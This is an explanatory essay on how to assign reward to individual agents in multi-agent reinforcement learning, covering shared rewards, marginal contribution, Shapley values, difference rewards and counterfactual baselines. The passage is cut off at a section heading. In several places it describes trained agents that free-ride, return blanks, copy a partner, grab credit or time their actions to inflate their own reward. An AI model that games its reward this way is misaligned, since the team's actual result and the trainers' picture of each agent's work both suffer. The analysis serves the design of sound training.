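# Rewarding AI agents for being pivotal rather than for outcomes

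## Team rewards, credit and what it means to be pivotal

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that preceded a high reward. With one agent, the reward can measure how well the task went. When several agents work on the same task, there is still only one result, and the designer has to decide how much reward each agent gets for it. This is the multi-agent credit assignment problem. Much of the theory comes from economists and game theorists, who worked on similar problems such as how to pay the members of a team or divide a joint profit.

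The simplest solution is a shared reward, which gives every agent the full team result. The main alternative is a rule that rewards each agent for the difference it made. An agent is pivotal if the result would have been different without it, so this rule rewards agents for being pivotal. Whether this helps the team depends on how the rule measures the difference and how the agents' work fits together.

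### One score for several agents

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model to audit software documentation. The researchers planted contradictions in the text, and each agent reported pairs of passages that it thought conflicted. The team submitted its members' combined reports, without duplicates, and received a single F1 score. This score is 2h/(r + t), where r is the number of distinct reports, h is the number of those that are correct, and t is the number of contradictions in the documents. Finding more contradictions raises the score, and false reports lower it.

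The team's score is based on the joint list, but the training algorithm requires a reward for each agent. The designer could score each agent's own list, but then two agents that report the same contradiction both get full credit for it, even though it counts only once toward the team's score. If the designer instead gives every agent the team's score, an agent whose reports are all wrong gets the same reward as the agents that found the contradictions.

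Choosing between team and individual rewards is harder when agents have different roles. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, give the example of a team in which one agent plans, another queries a database and a third interprets the results. The final answer gets a single score between 0 and 1, and it is not obvious what the plan is worth by itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to individual rewards because encouraging collaboration that way requires a complex reward design for each agent. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives its coder and tester a shared reward, the fraction of unit tests that the finished program passes, and also gives each a reward specific to its role.

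Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe the general problem of deriving a private utility function for each agent from a single utility function for the whole system. Each agent should have a realistic chance of optimising its private function, and the agents' combined behaviour should then do well on the system's function. A shared reward meets the second requirement by construction, because an agent's reward can rise only if the team's result improves. The usual complaints about shared rewards are that they are noisy and that they reward agents that do nothing.

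A shared reward is a noisy measure of what any one agent contributed. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) points out that a useful action, a redundant one and one with no effect all earn the same shared reward. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* adds that the problem grows with the team, because every other agent's actions also change the score. For example, if nine agents each add an independent random amount to the result, with equal variance, one agent's behaviour accounts for a ninth of the variation in its own reward. Longer tasks plausibly have a similar effect. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues that the signal for any single decision becomes harder to distinguish as the record of the team's work lengthens, though the argument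 is qualitative and does not include a rate.

A team can learn despite this kind of noise. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained an organisation in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same model weights. Apart from small penalties for faulty tool calls, every agent received the same collective signal, with no estimate of individual contributions. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Kimi K2.5's developers had earlier trained only the agent that directs the others and frozen the rest, citing ambiguity about credit. Avalon-M1 shows that this precaution is not always necessary. Zarov and colleagues offer their method as a baseline, which leaves open whether individual credit would have done better.

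Training can produce agents that contribute almost nothing but still share the team's reward. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems, one planning and the other reasoning. After the pair was trained on the final outcome, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or copied the planner, and the pair's score on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.0 to 74.4. The researchers attribute part of this apparent shirking to the training formula, which divides by the number of turns in the conversation. This favours short conversations, and conversations with a passive partner tend to be short. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

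"Lazy agents" in older work can also be explained without assuming that they free-ride. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two soccer players who learn from the number of goals their team scores. When the weaker player shoots, the team does worse on average, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Both explanations work even if effort carries no penalty for the agent, so idleness in a trained team is weak evidence that its members have learned to save effort by leaving the work to their partners.

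### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

The difference an agent made depends on what the others would have achieved without it. Let N be the set of all n agents, and let v(S) be the result that a group S would achieve on its own, with v(∅) = 0. Agent i's marginal contribution is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the team's result minus the result it would have had without i. It is zero unless the agent is pivotal, and negative if the team would have done better without it.

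In the documentation audit, v(S) is easy to compute by deleting the absent agents' reports and scoring the list again. For a team that works in sequence, computing it requires constructing a run that never happened. Yang and colleagues propose replaying the original run up to the missing agent's first turn, then letting the remaining agents continue with a stand-in, such as silence or a frozen reference model. The choice of stand-in matters a great deal, because a planner may be worth the entire score when compared with silence but very little when compared with a competent substitute.

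The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, looks at more than one absence. Imagine assembling the team one agent at a time and crediting each agent with the change in value when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

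Here |S| is the number of agents in S, and the fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The resulting credits have four attractive properties. They add up to exactly v(N), which game theorists call efficiency; a payment rule with this property is budget-balanced. Two agents that add the same amount to every group receive the same credit (symmetry). An agent that adds nothing to any group receives nothing (the null-player property). An agent's credit for two tasks together equals the sum of its credits for each (additivity). Shapley proved that only one rule has all four properties, and *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) extends the theorem to cases in which an agent could have reached its result by another route.

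This method can take a lot of computation because a team of nine has 512 possible groups, and when finding v(S) requires a fresh run, every group has to be run or approximated.

### A task worth 12 points

Suppose agents A and B face a task worth 12 points, and ignore for now the effort it takes. The agents are substitutes if either can do the task alone, and complements if the task needs both. In a third case, each independently adds 6 points.

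| How the work fits together | Value of A alone, B alone | Shared reward, each | Marginal contribution, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes: either suffices | 12, 12 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Complements: both needed | 0, 0 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Independent: each adds 6 | 6, 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

With substitutes, removing A leaves B to finish the job, so A's marginal contribution is 12 − 12 = 0, and the same goes for B. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the agents can arrive. The first to arrive adds 12 and the second adds nothing, so each agent gets (12 + 0)/2 = 6. With complements, the second to arrive adds all 12 points, and the average is again 6.

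Marginal contributions add up to 0, 24 and 12 in the three versions, so they match the value of the task only when the agents' work is independent. The essay *Shapley values*, on Nuño Sempere's website, gives a familiar example of a zero total. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other, so each has a marginal contribution of zero. A marginal contribution measures the effect of removing one contributor while all the others remain, so these zeros don't imply that calculus would still have been invented if both had been absent.

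Shapley values always add up to the team's total, but here both agents get 6 in every row, because efficiency and symmetry alone require an equal split between two interchangeable agents. A designer who sees only the Shapley values therefore cannot tell a team with a spare member from a team that would fail if either agent left. Yang and colleagues claim that an agent duplicating another's work earns close to zero under Shapley credit, but in the substitutes row the duplicate earns half. With n interchangeable agents, each share is 12/n, which is close to zero only when n is large.

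These effects can occur together in the audit. Suppose the documents contain two contradictions. A and B both report the same one, and C reports a pair that does not conflict. The team scores 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2, and a shared reward gives each agent 1/2. Without C the score would have been 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3, so C's marginal contribution is −1/6. A and B each have a marginal contribution of zero, because the other reports the same contradiction. The Shapley values are 11/36 each for A and B and −1/9 for C. C's penalty is smaller than 1/6 because in a third of the orders C joins first, when the score is zero and cannot fall.

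Predicting what agents will do takes more than knowing how a rule rewards them, since each agent's best choice may depend on the others' choices. The standard tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Take the complements version under a shared reward, and let each agent either work or stay idle. Both working is an equilibrium in which each agent receives 12. Both staying idle is also an equilibrium, because an agent that starts working alone still produces nothing. With substitutes, both staying idle is no longer an equilibrium, because either agent can get 12 by starting to work. So, depending on the task, a team can remain idle even when the reward perfectly matches its goal.

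### Reports, training signals and payments

People use the word "credit" for several things that call for different standards.

Sometimes credit is a report of who did what, which a developer uses to repair the system. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and tested automated ways of assigning blame. The best method correctly identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. A bad report wastes the developer's time, but it does not by itself change how the agents behave.

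Credit can also be a training signal, which a trainer computes after a run and uses to adjust the model. In the wildfire benchmark, the simulator replays one step under the same random draw but without one agent's fire suppression, and credits that agent with the burning it prevented. This is a difference reward, which is the team's result minus a baseline, the counterfactual result when the agent's action is removed or replaced. Under certain conditions, such rewards provably preserve the team's goal. The agent doesn't need to know about the calculation. Wolpert and Tumer argued that designers of such systems have an advantage over economists because they can set the agents' entire "psychology", and so don't need auctions or other ways to elicit honesty. That seems right for a learner that starts with no preferences, but less so for a language model that already has habits from earlier training.

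Finally, credit can be a payment whose rule the agent knows in advance and can plan around. Credit that accurately describes who contributed what may then create bad incentives. In Doron-Arad and Mossel's main construction, a creator chooses between ways of producing a piece of work. One way yields a tiny value, all of it the creator's own contribution, while the others yield a value of 1, all of it due to somebody else's earlier work. Shapley credit describes each case correctly, but it gives the creator something for the nearly worthless version and nothing for the good ones, so a creator who wants credit picks the worst outcome available.

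A training signal can work much like a payment. Training strengthens whatever behavior raised the reward, so an agent can acquire a habit that suits the reward rule without reasoning about the rule. An equilibrium argument about payments can therefore show where training might settle, but not whether it will get there.

Waiting until others have committed is one of three such habits that come up repeatedly. In the essay on Sempere's website, two donors can each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000. One of them waits until the other has paid, treats that gift as settled and claims the project's whole value. The same habit can arise in the 12-point task under a rule that credits each agent with the change in value when it acts. If the agents are complements, the last to act gets all 12 points, so the rule encourages waiting. If they are substitutes, the first to act gets all 12, so the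 rule encourages a rush.

Free-riding means benefiting from a result while leaving the work to others. A shared reward encourages it when agents are substitutes, because A can leave the job to B and still receive 12. When they are complements, A would lose its own reward by staying idle.

Credit-grabbing means acting to raise one's measured share of a result without raising the result by as much. If A is already doing a job that needs only one agent, B can join in and raise its own Shapley value from 0 to 6 while adding nothing to the team's 12 points. A reward based on marginal contribution would give B nothing for joining. If the agents are complements, so that the job needs both, B's joining raises the team's result by 12 and B's Shapley value by only 6. In that case, the same Shapley rule rewards B for doing what the team needs.

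## Why paying for marginal contribution can preserve the team's goal

In the 12-point task, the agents' marginal contributions add up to 0, 12 or 24, depending on how their work fits together. This variation need not mislead the agents, because each one responds to how its reward changes when it changes its own action. Those changes can exactly match the changes in the team's result even when the total reward does not match the result.

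### The baseline cancels out

Let aᵢ be agent i's action, a₋ᵢ the other agents' actions, and G the team's result. Suppose a designer pays agent i the difference reward

$$D_i(a_i,a_{-i}) = G(a_i,a_{-i}) - B_i(a_{-i}),$$

where the baseline Bᵢ may depend on what the others do but not on what i does. If the others' actions stay fixed and i switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′, its reward changes by

$$\bigl[G(a_i',a_{-i})-B_i(a_{-i})\bigr]-\bigl[G(a_i,a_{-i})-B_i(a_{-i})\bigr]=G(a_i',a_{-i})-G(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

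Agent i gains exactly what the team gains, so its best choice, given the others' actions, is the one that maximises G. Marginal contribution is the special case in which the baseline is the result the others would get without i.

In the earlier documentation audit, A and B made the same correct report, C's report was false, and the team scored 1/2. If A reports the other contradiction instead, the team has three distinct reports, two of them correct, and its score rises to 4/(3 + 2) = 4/5. Without A, the team would score 1/2 in both cases. A's marginal contribution therefore rises from 0 to 3/10, the same increase as in the team's score. A rule that scored each agent's own list would give A 2/3 for either report, so A would have no reason to switch.

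The proof requires only that the agent cannot affect the baseline. The baseline doesn't have to be accurate or even describe a realistic alternative. For example, subtracting a million points from everyone's reward would leave their best choices the same. The requirement can fail in tasks that unfold over time, because an agent's early action may change what the others do later.

Since each agent has the same best responses as under a shared reward, the two rules also have the same Nash equilibria. Game theorists call this a potential game, meaning that one common function, here G, rises whenever an agent improves its own payoff by changing only its own action. If the agents have finitely many actions and take turns making such improvements, G rises each time, so they can never return to an earlier combination of actions and must eventually stop at an equilibrium. The best possible result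 is always an equilibrium, but there may be others. For example, when the 12-point task needs both agents, both staying idle is an equilibrium under either rule.

### Factoredness and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer wanted private utilities that serve the whole system and that agents can realistically optimise. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave both requirements a mathematical form. They call a system factored if, for every agent and every pair of situations that differ only in what that agent does, the agent's utility gᵢ ranks the two situations in the same way as G:

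$$g_i(a_i',a_{-i})\ge g_i(a_i,a_{-i})\iff G(a_i',a_{-i})\ge G(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

A shared reward satisfies this trivially, and the cancellation argument shows that every difference reward does too.

Learnability measures how strongly an agent's utility responds to its own behaviour, compared with everyone else's. In simplified notation, for a utility that varies smoothly with the agents' actions, it is

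$$\lambda_i=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{a_i}g_i\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{a_{-i}}g_i\rVert}.$$

Subtracting a baseline leaves the numerator unchanged, because the baseline does not depend on aᵢ. The subtraction shrinks the denominator if the baseline rises and falls with G as the other agents act. A good baseline therefore removes much of the variation in an agent's reward that the agent did not cause.

The difference reward that Wolpert and his coauthors used most is the wonderful life utility,

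$$\mathrm{WLU}_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(c_i,a_{-i}),$$

where cᵢ is a fixed action, such as doing nothing. The name comes from Frank Capra's film, in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never lived. For tasks that unfold over time, the 1999 version does not rerun history without the agent. It sets everything the agent could have influenced to a fixed value and recalculates G. This prevents the agent from moving its own baseline, and the designer needs no model of how the system would otherwise have developed. The designer does need to know what the agent could have influenced.

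Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 agents choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y·e^(−y/6), which is highest at six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar fills up. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Agents trained on the wonderful life utility found this arrangement more than 30 times as fast as agents with a shared reward, which took 6,500 weeks.

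A rule that divided each night's value equally among its visitors did much worse. Its payments are budget-balanced, and any change that benefits every agent must also benefit the team, yet the total fell as the agents learned. After 2,000 weeks, the weekly total in a typical run was 3.25, compared with 6.01 under the shared reward and 13.05 under the wonderful life utility. If an agent moved from the crowded night, which had 132 visitors, to a night with six, its equal share would rise to e^(−7/6), or about 0.31, far more than it received before. But its arrival would lower the value of the night it joined by about 0.03. Its wonderful life utility would fall by the same amount, so an agent rewarded with that utility would stay where it is.

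Two baselines can give agents identical incentives and still differ greatly in how well the agents learn. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated 100 people choosing formats for their home music systems. One baseline was the outcome if the person had chosen no format, which makes the reward a plain marginal contribution and closely resembles the Groves mechanism from economics. The other was the outcome if the person had chosen every format. Both are valid, but in this simulation the second did better by a factor of more than 100.

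The same researchers derived a baseline that maximises learnability, under approximations they describe as usually benign. It is the average result over the agent's own possible actions, while the others' actions stay fixed. Subtracting it gives the aristocrat utility,

$$\mathrm{AU}_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-\sum_b f_i(b)\,G(b,a_{-i}),$$

where fᵢ(b) is the weight on action b. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* compared it with alternatives on the problem of choosing a subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancel out. With 1,000 devices, agents using the aristocrat utility did up to 20 times better than a greedy search. They were also the only ones to benefit from larger collections by more than random selection did. Agents with the wonderful life utility did not, although their incentives were equally well aligned.

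### The COMA baseline

Difference rewards are awkward to use in complicated environments. The designer needs to know what the reward would have been under another action, which may require a separate simulation for every agent, and has to pick a sensible default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both with a method called COMA. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward the team can expect after taking joint action a in state s. COMA then gives agent i the signal

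$$A_i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_b\pi_i(b\mid\tau_i)\,Q\bigl(s,(b,a_{-i})\bigr),$$

where πᵢ(b | τᵢ) is the agent's current probability of choosing b, given what it has observed and done so far. This is the aristocrat utility with Q in place of G and the agent's own policy as the weights.

Using the agent's own policy can create a circularity, because the policy and the reward then depend on each other. Foerster and colleagues note that earlier work on learners that estimate the value of each action avoided the aristocrat utility for this reason. COMA instead adjusts action probabilities directly, and they prove that its baseline does not change the average adjustment. The baseline changes with the policy, but at any given moment it does not depend on which action the agent draws.

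"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA by training small teams of StarCraft units, each with its own controller and a limited view. To isolate the effect of the counterfactual baseline, the paper compared COMA with a version that used the estimated value of the state as the baseline for every agent. COMA's average win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher in each of the four scenarios, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of them.

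*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) argues that Q is hard to learn, particularly with many agents, because the critic's training targets shift as its own estimates change. The paper's method applies the aristocrat formula to the immediate reward at each step and adds up the results. The proof that this preserves the average update assumes that none of the baselines depend on the agent's present action, but that action can change the later states in which the method calculates them. The proof therefore holds for one-step tasks but not, in general, for longer ones.

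### What a contribution signal can improve

A language model draws its output from a probability distribution, which training changes. In a policy-gradient method, agent i adjusts its parameters θᵢ along ΨᵢXᵢ. Here Xᵢ is the agent's training signal, and the score Ψᵢ = ∇ log πᵢ(Aᵢ | H) is the direction that makes its output Aᵢ more likely given the history H. If every agent's signal is the shared reward G, the average adjustment points in the direction that most rapidly increases J, the team's expected result.

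Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, analyse teams of language models whose outputs pass through a mechanism, such as a router that picks one answer to deploy. Only the deployed answer receives a reward. Their Lemma 1 says that subtracting a baseline Bᵢ leaves the average adjustment unchanged whenever

$$\mathbb E[B_i\mid H,A_i]=\mathbb E[B_i\mid H],$$

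which means that learning agent i's output does not change the expected baseline. This is slightly weaker than requiring that the baseline never depend on the output. The proof uses the fact that probabilities always add up to one, so the average score is zero:

$$\mathbb E[\Psi_i\mid H]=\sum_a\pi_i(a\mid H)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a\mid H)=\nabla\sum_a\pi_i(a\mid H)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Under the lemma's condition, E[ΨᵢBᵢ] is the average of E[Bᵢ | H] × E[Ψᵢ | H], which is also zero. It follows that

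$$\mathbb E[\Psi_i(G-B_i)]=\mathbb E[\Psi_iG]=\nabla_{\theta_i}J.$$

A learned baseline satisfies the condition as long as it doesn't use the agent's own output, even if it is badly wrong. A bad baseline makes the agent's credit a poor measure of its contribution, but the credit is still a valid training signal. Some common rules violate the condition. For example, rewarding only the agent whose answer the router selects biases training towards being selected.

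Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways of leaving an agent out of the counterfactual. Removal deletes the agent and runs the smaller team. Their other method, which they call retention, keeps the agent in the team but averages over the outputs it could have produced under its current policy, as if redrawing its answer. In their example, a router deploys agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a right answer earns 1. If agent 1 is absent, the router always deploys agent 2's answer. Suppose also that agent 1 is right 60% of the time and that the router's probabilities do not depend on the answers. Averaging over the router's choice gives these signals for agent 1:

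| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Shared reward | Contribution by removal | Contribution by redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.48 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.48 |

When both answers are right, agent 1's contribution measured by removal is zero, because agent 2 would have been right anyway. Measured by redrawing, it is 0.32, because agent 1 did better than it usually does. But under all three signals, agent 1 receives 0.8 more for a right answer than for a wrong one, whatever agent 2 answers, so on average training pushes it towards right answers equally strongly under each.

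Removing an agent only makes sense if the smaller team can still function. It works for a router with several candidates, but a pipeline may stop running without its middle agent. Redrawing the agent's output works in both cases. It also remains valid when the counterfactual averages over other agents' outputs, because everyone is still in the team. If other agents are removed instead, rewarding an agent for its contribution to the smaller group may favor outputs that help that group but not the full team. This matters for Shapley credit, which averages an agent's contributions to groups of every size. Shapley credit is a valid training signal with redrawing, but with removal, Ben-Gal and Tong's results guarantee this only for the agent's contribution to the full team.

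Any signal that meets the lemma's condition produces the same average adjustment as the shared reward, so a contribution signal that meets it can help only by lowering noise. This may make learning faster or more stable, but the team's objective stays the same. If a team trained on such a signal cooperates better than one trained on the shared reward, the explanation must involve more reliable updates.

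### Three sources of noise

Noise here means the variance of an agent's update, added up over all its parameters. For a signal equal to the reward minus a baseline, possibly with some estimation error, Ben-Gal and Tong split it into three parts:

$$\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(\Psi_iX_i)=\underbrace{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\Psi_i(\bar g-B^\star)\bigr)}_{\text{floor}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[\bar\omega_i(\beta-B^\star)^2\bigr]}_{\text{baseline mismatch}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[\omega_i\zeta^2\bigr]}_{\text{remaining noise}}.$$

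In this formula, ḡ is the expected reward once all the agents have produced their outputs, and β is the signal's baseline, which may depend on the other agents' outputs. The term ζ is whatever randomness remains in the signal after that, such as the router's luck. The weight ωᵢ is the squared length of the score Ψᵢ, and ω̄ᵢ is its average given the history. B* is the best baseline, the expected reward given the others' outputs, weighted by ωᵢ:

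$$B^\star=\frac{\mathbb E[\omega_iG\mid H,A_{-i}]}{\bar\omega_i}.$$

No signal of this kind can get below the floor. The mismatch grows with the squared distance between the chosen baseline and the best one. The remaining noise depends on the mechanism and on how the designer estimates the contribution.

All three parts are easy to calculate for the two-agent router. Suppose agent 2's answer is right, and a single parameter, the log-odds, controls agent 1's 60% chance of being right. The score is then 0.4 when agent 1 is right and −0.6 when it is wrong. The floor happens to be zero in this case, which leaves the other two parts:

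| Signal for agent 1 | Baseline | Mismatch | Router noise | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.088 |
| Removal | 1 | 0.055 | 0.023 | 0.078 |
| Redrawing | 0.68 | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Best baseline | 0.52 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Removal barely improves on the shared reward because its baseline of 1 is almost as far above the best value as the shared reward's baseline of 0 is below it. Redrawing uses the average reward, 0.68, as its baseline and cuts the variance by two-thirds. The best baseline is lower than 0.68 because wrong answers have a larger score here and so get more weight.

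A designer usually has to estimate contributions, and this can add more noise than the baseline removes. Ben-Gal and Tong measured noise as the mean squared size of updates for agents built on a small Llama model and working on school mathematics problems. The exact removal contribution had 0.37 times the noise of a shared reward, but calculating it requires grading every answer, including those the router did not deploy. An estimate based only on deployed answers had 1.90 times the noise of a shared reward early in training and 15.4 times later. This estimate divides by the router's selection probabilities, so errors become very large once the router rarely picks some agents. A modified signal without that division reduced the noise to 0.73 times that of a shared reward, but it no longer measures the contribution accurately.

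Rewarding marginal contribution can reduce noise more in larger teams, because a shared reward includes every other agent's luck. For agents in one role, the noise of a removal estimate before training was 0.41 times that of the shared reward with three agents and 0.09 times with nine. The researchers found faster learning only in the larger team. Their theory does not cover GRPO, a popular training algorithm for language models, when it divides rewards by their standard deviation. With that step, the modified signal was 1.92 times as noisy as the shared reward.

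### Choosing between equilibria, teams and tasks

The cancellation argument holds the other agents' actions fixed. When several agents change their actions together, the baselines can change too, so an agent's reward may rise while the team's result falls.

An example from the essay on Sempere's website has two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If a half-funded P produces nothing, the main possibilities are:

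| Alice funds | Bob funds | Total value | Alice's marginal contribution | Bob's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Q | R | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | P | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| P | R | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Funding P together is an equilibrium, because a donor who left for another project would reduce the total from 15 to 10. Funding Q and R separately is also an equilibrium, because a donor who switched to P would reduce the total from 20 to 10. In both cases the donor's marginal contribution would fall by the same amount as the total, as the proof requires. Yet each donor's marginal contribution is higher in the worse equilibrium (15) than in the better one (10).

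Moving both donors from Q and R to P lowers the total by 5, but it also lowers each donor's baseline by 10. Alice's baseline is 10 when Bob funds R and zero when he funds P, which cannot go ahead without her. Her marginal contribution therefore rises by 5. A shared reward does not have this problem because it has no baseline and ranks outcomes by their total.

Agents trained on marginal contributions need not drift towards P. Suppose Alice expects Bob to fund P with probability p. Her expected marginal contribution is 15p if she funds P and 10 if she funds Q, so she prefers P when p is above 2/3. With a shared reward, she would compare 15p + 10(1 − p) with 10p + 20(1 − p), and the threshold is again 2/3. An agent that only adjusts its own behaviour to what it expects from the others therefore has no more reason to choose P than it would under a shared reward. If the donors can negotiate,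 however, a shared reward would lead them to agree on Q and R, while under marginal contributions both would gain credit by agreeing on P.

In the essay's larger example, 20 people can either work on one project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each run their own project worth 10. The separate projects produce 200 in total, but each person's marginal contribution is 100 in the joint project and only 10 outside it. More generally, if n people can work on a joint project worth V that needs all of them, or run separate projects worth w each, everyone's marginal contribution is higher in the joint project whenever V is greater than w, but the joint project is better overall only when V is greater than nw. Individual credit favours the worse outcome when V is between w and nw, and this range widens as the group grows.

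A group can avoid the mistake by calculating its impact as a group. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes four organisations that are all necessary for a benefit x. Each has a counterfactual impact of x, but the group's impact is also x, because without the four organisations the world would lose x, not 4x. Likewise, Alice and Bob as a pair have an impact of 15 if they fund P and 20 if they fund Q and R.

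Predictions about the other agents can also cause the mistake. In *counterfactual credit assignment*, two people each press a red or a green button. They save three chickens if both press red and four if both press green. Alice thinks Bob will almost certainly press red, so she expects to save three by pressing red and only two by pressing green. She presses red, Bob sees this and does the same, and they save three. If she had pressed green, Bob would have achieved nothing by pressing red alone, so he would have had reason to press green too. Her mistake was to treat his choice as fixed when it depended on hers.

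Shapley credit ranks Alice and Bob's two equilibria correctly, giving each donor 7.5 when both fund P and 10 when they fund separate projects. But unlike marginal contribution, it can reward a donor for lowering the total. If Bob has already committed to P and the rule still splits its value equally, Alice gets 7.5 for completing P and 10 for funding Q. She would fund Q, and the total would fall from 15 to 10.

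Wolpert and colleagues noted in 1999 that factoredness does not cover changes by several agents at once. They also concluded that a factored system cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons. This is true if a tragedy means individual agents gain by making the team worse off, but a factored system can still settle on P.

Comparisons between tasks and teams have the same weakness. The 12-point task is worth the same to the team whether its agents are complements or substitutes, but an agent that could choose its team would prefer one where nobody could replace it. A developer who ranked agents by their average difference reward would also favour those that happened to work without a backup. By Lemma 1, the baseline can vary from task to task without affecting the average update if the designer assigns the tasks. But when the agent chooses its own task, that choice is one of its actions, so a baseline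 that varies with it no longer cancels out.

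## Timing: who waits, who rushes and who gets the credit

An agent can also gain credit by choosing when to act, because the same work may complete a project or add nothing, depending on what other agents have already done. Whether an agent gains by acting early or late depends on the credit rule and on how the agents' work fits together.

### Adding time and effort to the 12-point task

Order-based credit gives an agent the change in value at the moment it acts, with earlier moves taken as given. If Pᵢ is the set of agents that acted before agent i, its credit is

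$$v(P_i\cup\{i\})-v(P_i).$$

The credits add up to the final value because each agent starts from the value that the previous one reached. An agent's average credit over all possible orders is its Shapley value. But a real task happens in only one order, which the agents may be able to influence.

Suppose working on the 12-point task takes an agent 4 points of effort. Agents A and B act one at a time, each can see what the other has done, and either can wait. An agent's payoff is its credit minus its own effort.

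If the agents are complements, the first one to work produces nothing by itself, so it gets no credit and ends up with −4. The second completes the task and gets 12 − 4 = 8. The team would gain 12 − 8 = 4 from finishing, after subtracting both agents' effort, but each agent would rather stay idle and get 0 than go first and get −4, so nobody starts.

If the agents are substitutes, the first to work gets 12 − 4 = 8. The second could only repeat the job and lose 4, so it stays idle and gets 0. Each agent therefore does better by going first. If they rush and start at the same moment, they duplicate the effort and the team is left with 4 points instead of 8.

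A shared reward has the opposite effect. When the agents are complements and A has already worked, B gets 12 − 4 = 8 by finishing the job and nothing otherwise. A can predict that B will finish, so A is willing to start. Both staying idle was an equilibrium when the agents chose without seeing each other's work, but an agent that can move first and plan ahead can avoid it. When the agents are substitutes, the one that works gets 8 and the idle one gets 12, so each would rather leave the job to the other, and rewarding outcomes can cause waiting too.

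This waiting can lower the team's score. Suppose a deadline leaves one last chance to act, and A and B have to decide at the same time. An agent that works gets 8 points whatever the other does, while an idle agent gets, on average, 12 times the probability that the other works. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent works with probability 2/3, so neither works a ninth of the time and both work four-ninths of the time. After subtracting effort, the team averages about 5.3 points, compared with 8 if exactly one agent always worked. A designer could avoid this by subtracting everyone's effort from the shared reward, since both agents would then get 8 whichever of them did the job.

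Other rules assign credit after the task is over, based only on who worked. If two agents' efforts are complements and both worked, their marginal contributions and Shapley values don't depend on who went first. An agent may still care about the order if going first changes whether the other works. The table gives the payoffs after subtracting effort, with the first agent's payoff listed before the second's.

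| Credit rule | Complements, both work | Substitutes, second stays idle | Substitutes, second also works | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 8, 8 | 8, 12 | 8, 8 | Substitutes wait for each other |
| Order-based credit | −4, 8 | 8, 0 | 8, −4 | Complements wait; substitutes rush |
| Marginal contribution at the end | 8, 8 | 8, 0 | −4, −4 | Substitutes want to commit first |
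| Shapley value at the end | 2, 2 | 8, 0 | 2, 2 | No gain from going first or last |

When the agents are substitutes, a reward for marginal contribution, measured at the end, leaves A with 8 points after effort if it works alone. If B works too, neither is pivotal and both get nothing for their effort, so B stays out once A has committed. Under the Shapley rule, B gains by joining even though the job is already done, because its share of 6 exceeds its effort of 4. Both agents then end up with 2 points after effort, so going first has no advantage.

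If each agent independently adds 6 points, none of the four rules gives either agent a reason to wait or rush.

### When order-based credit encourages early work

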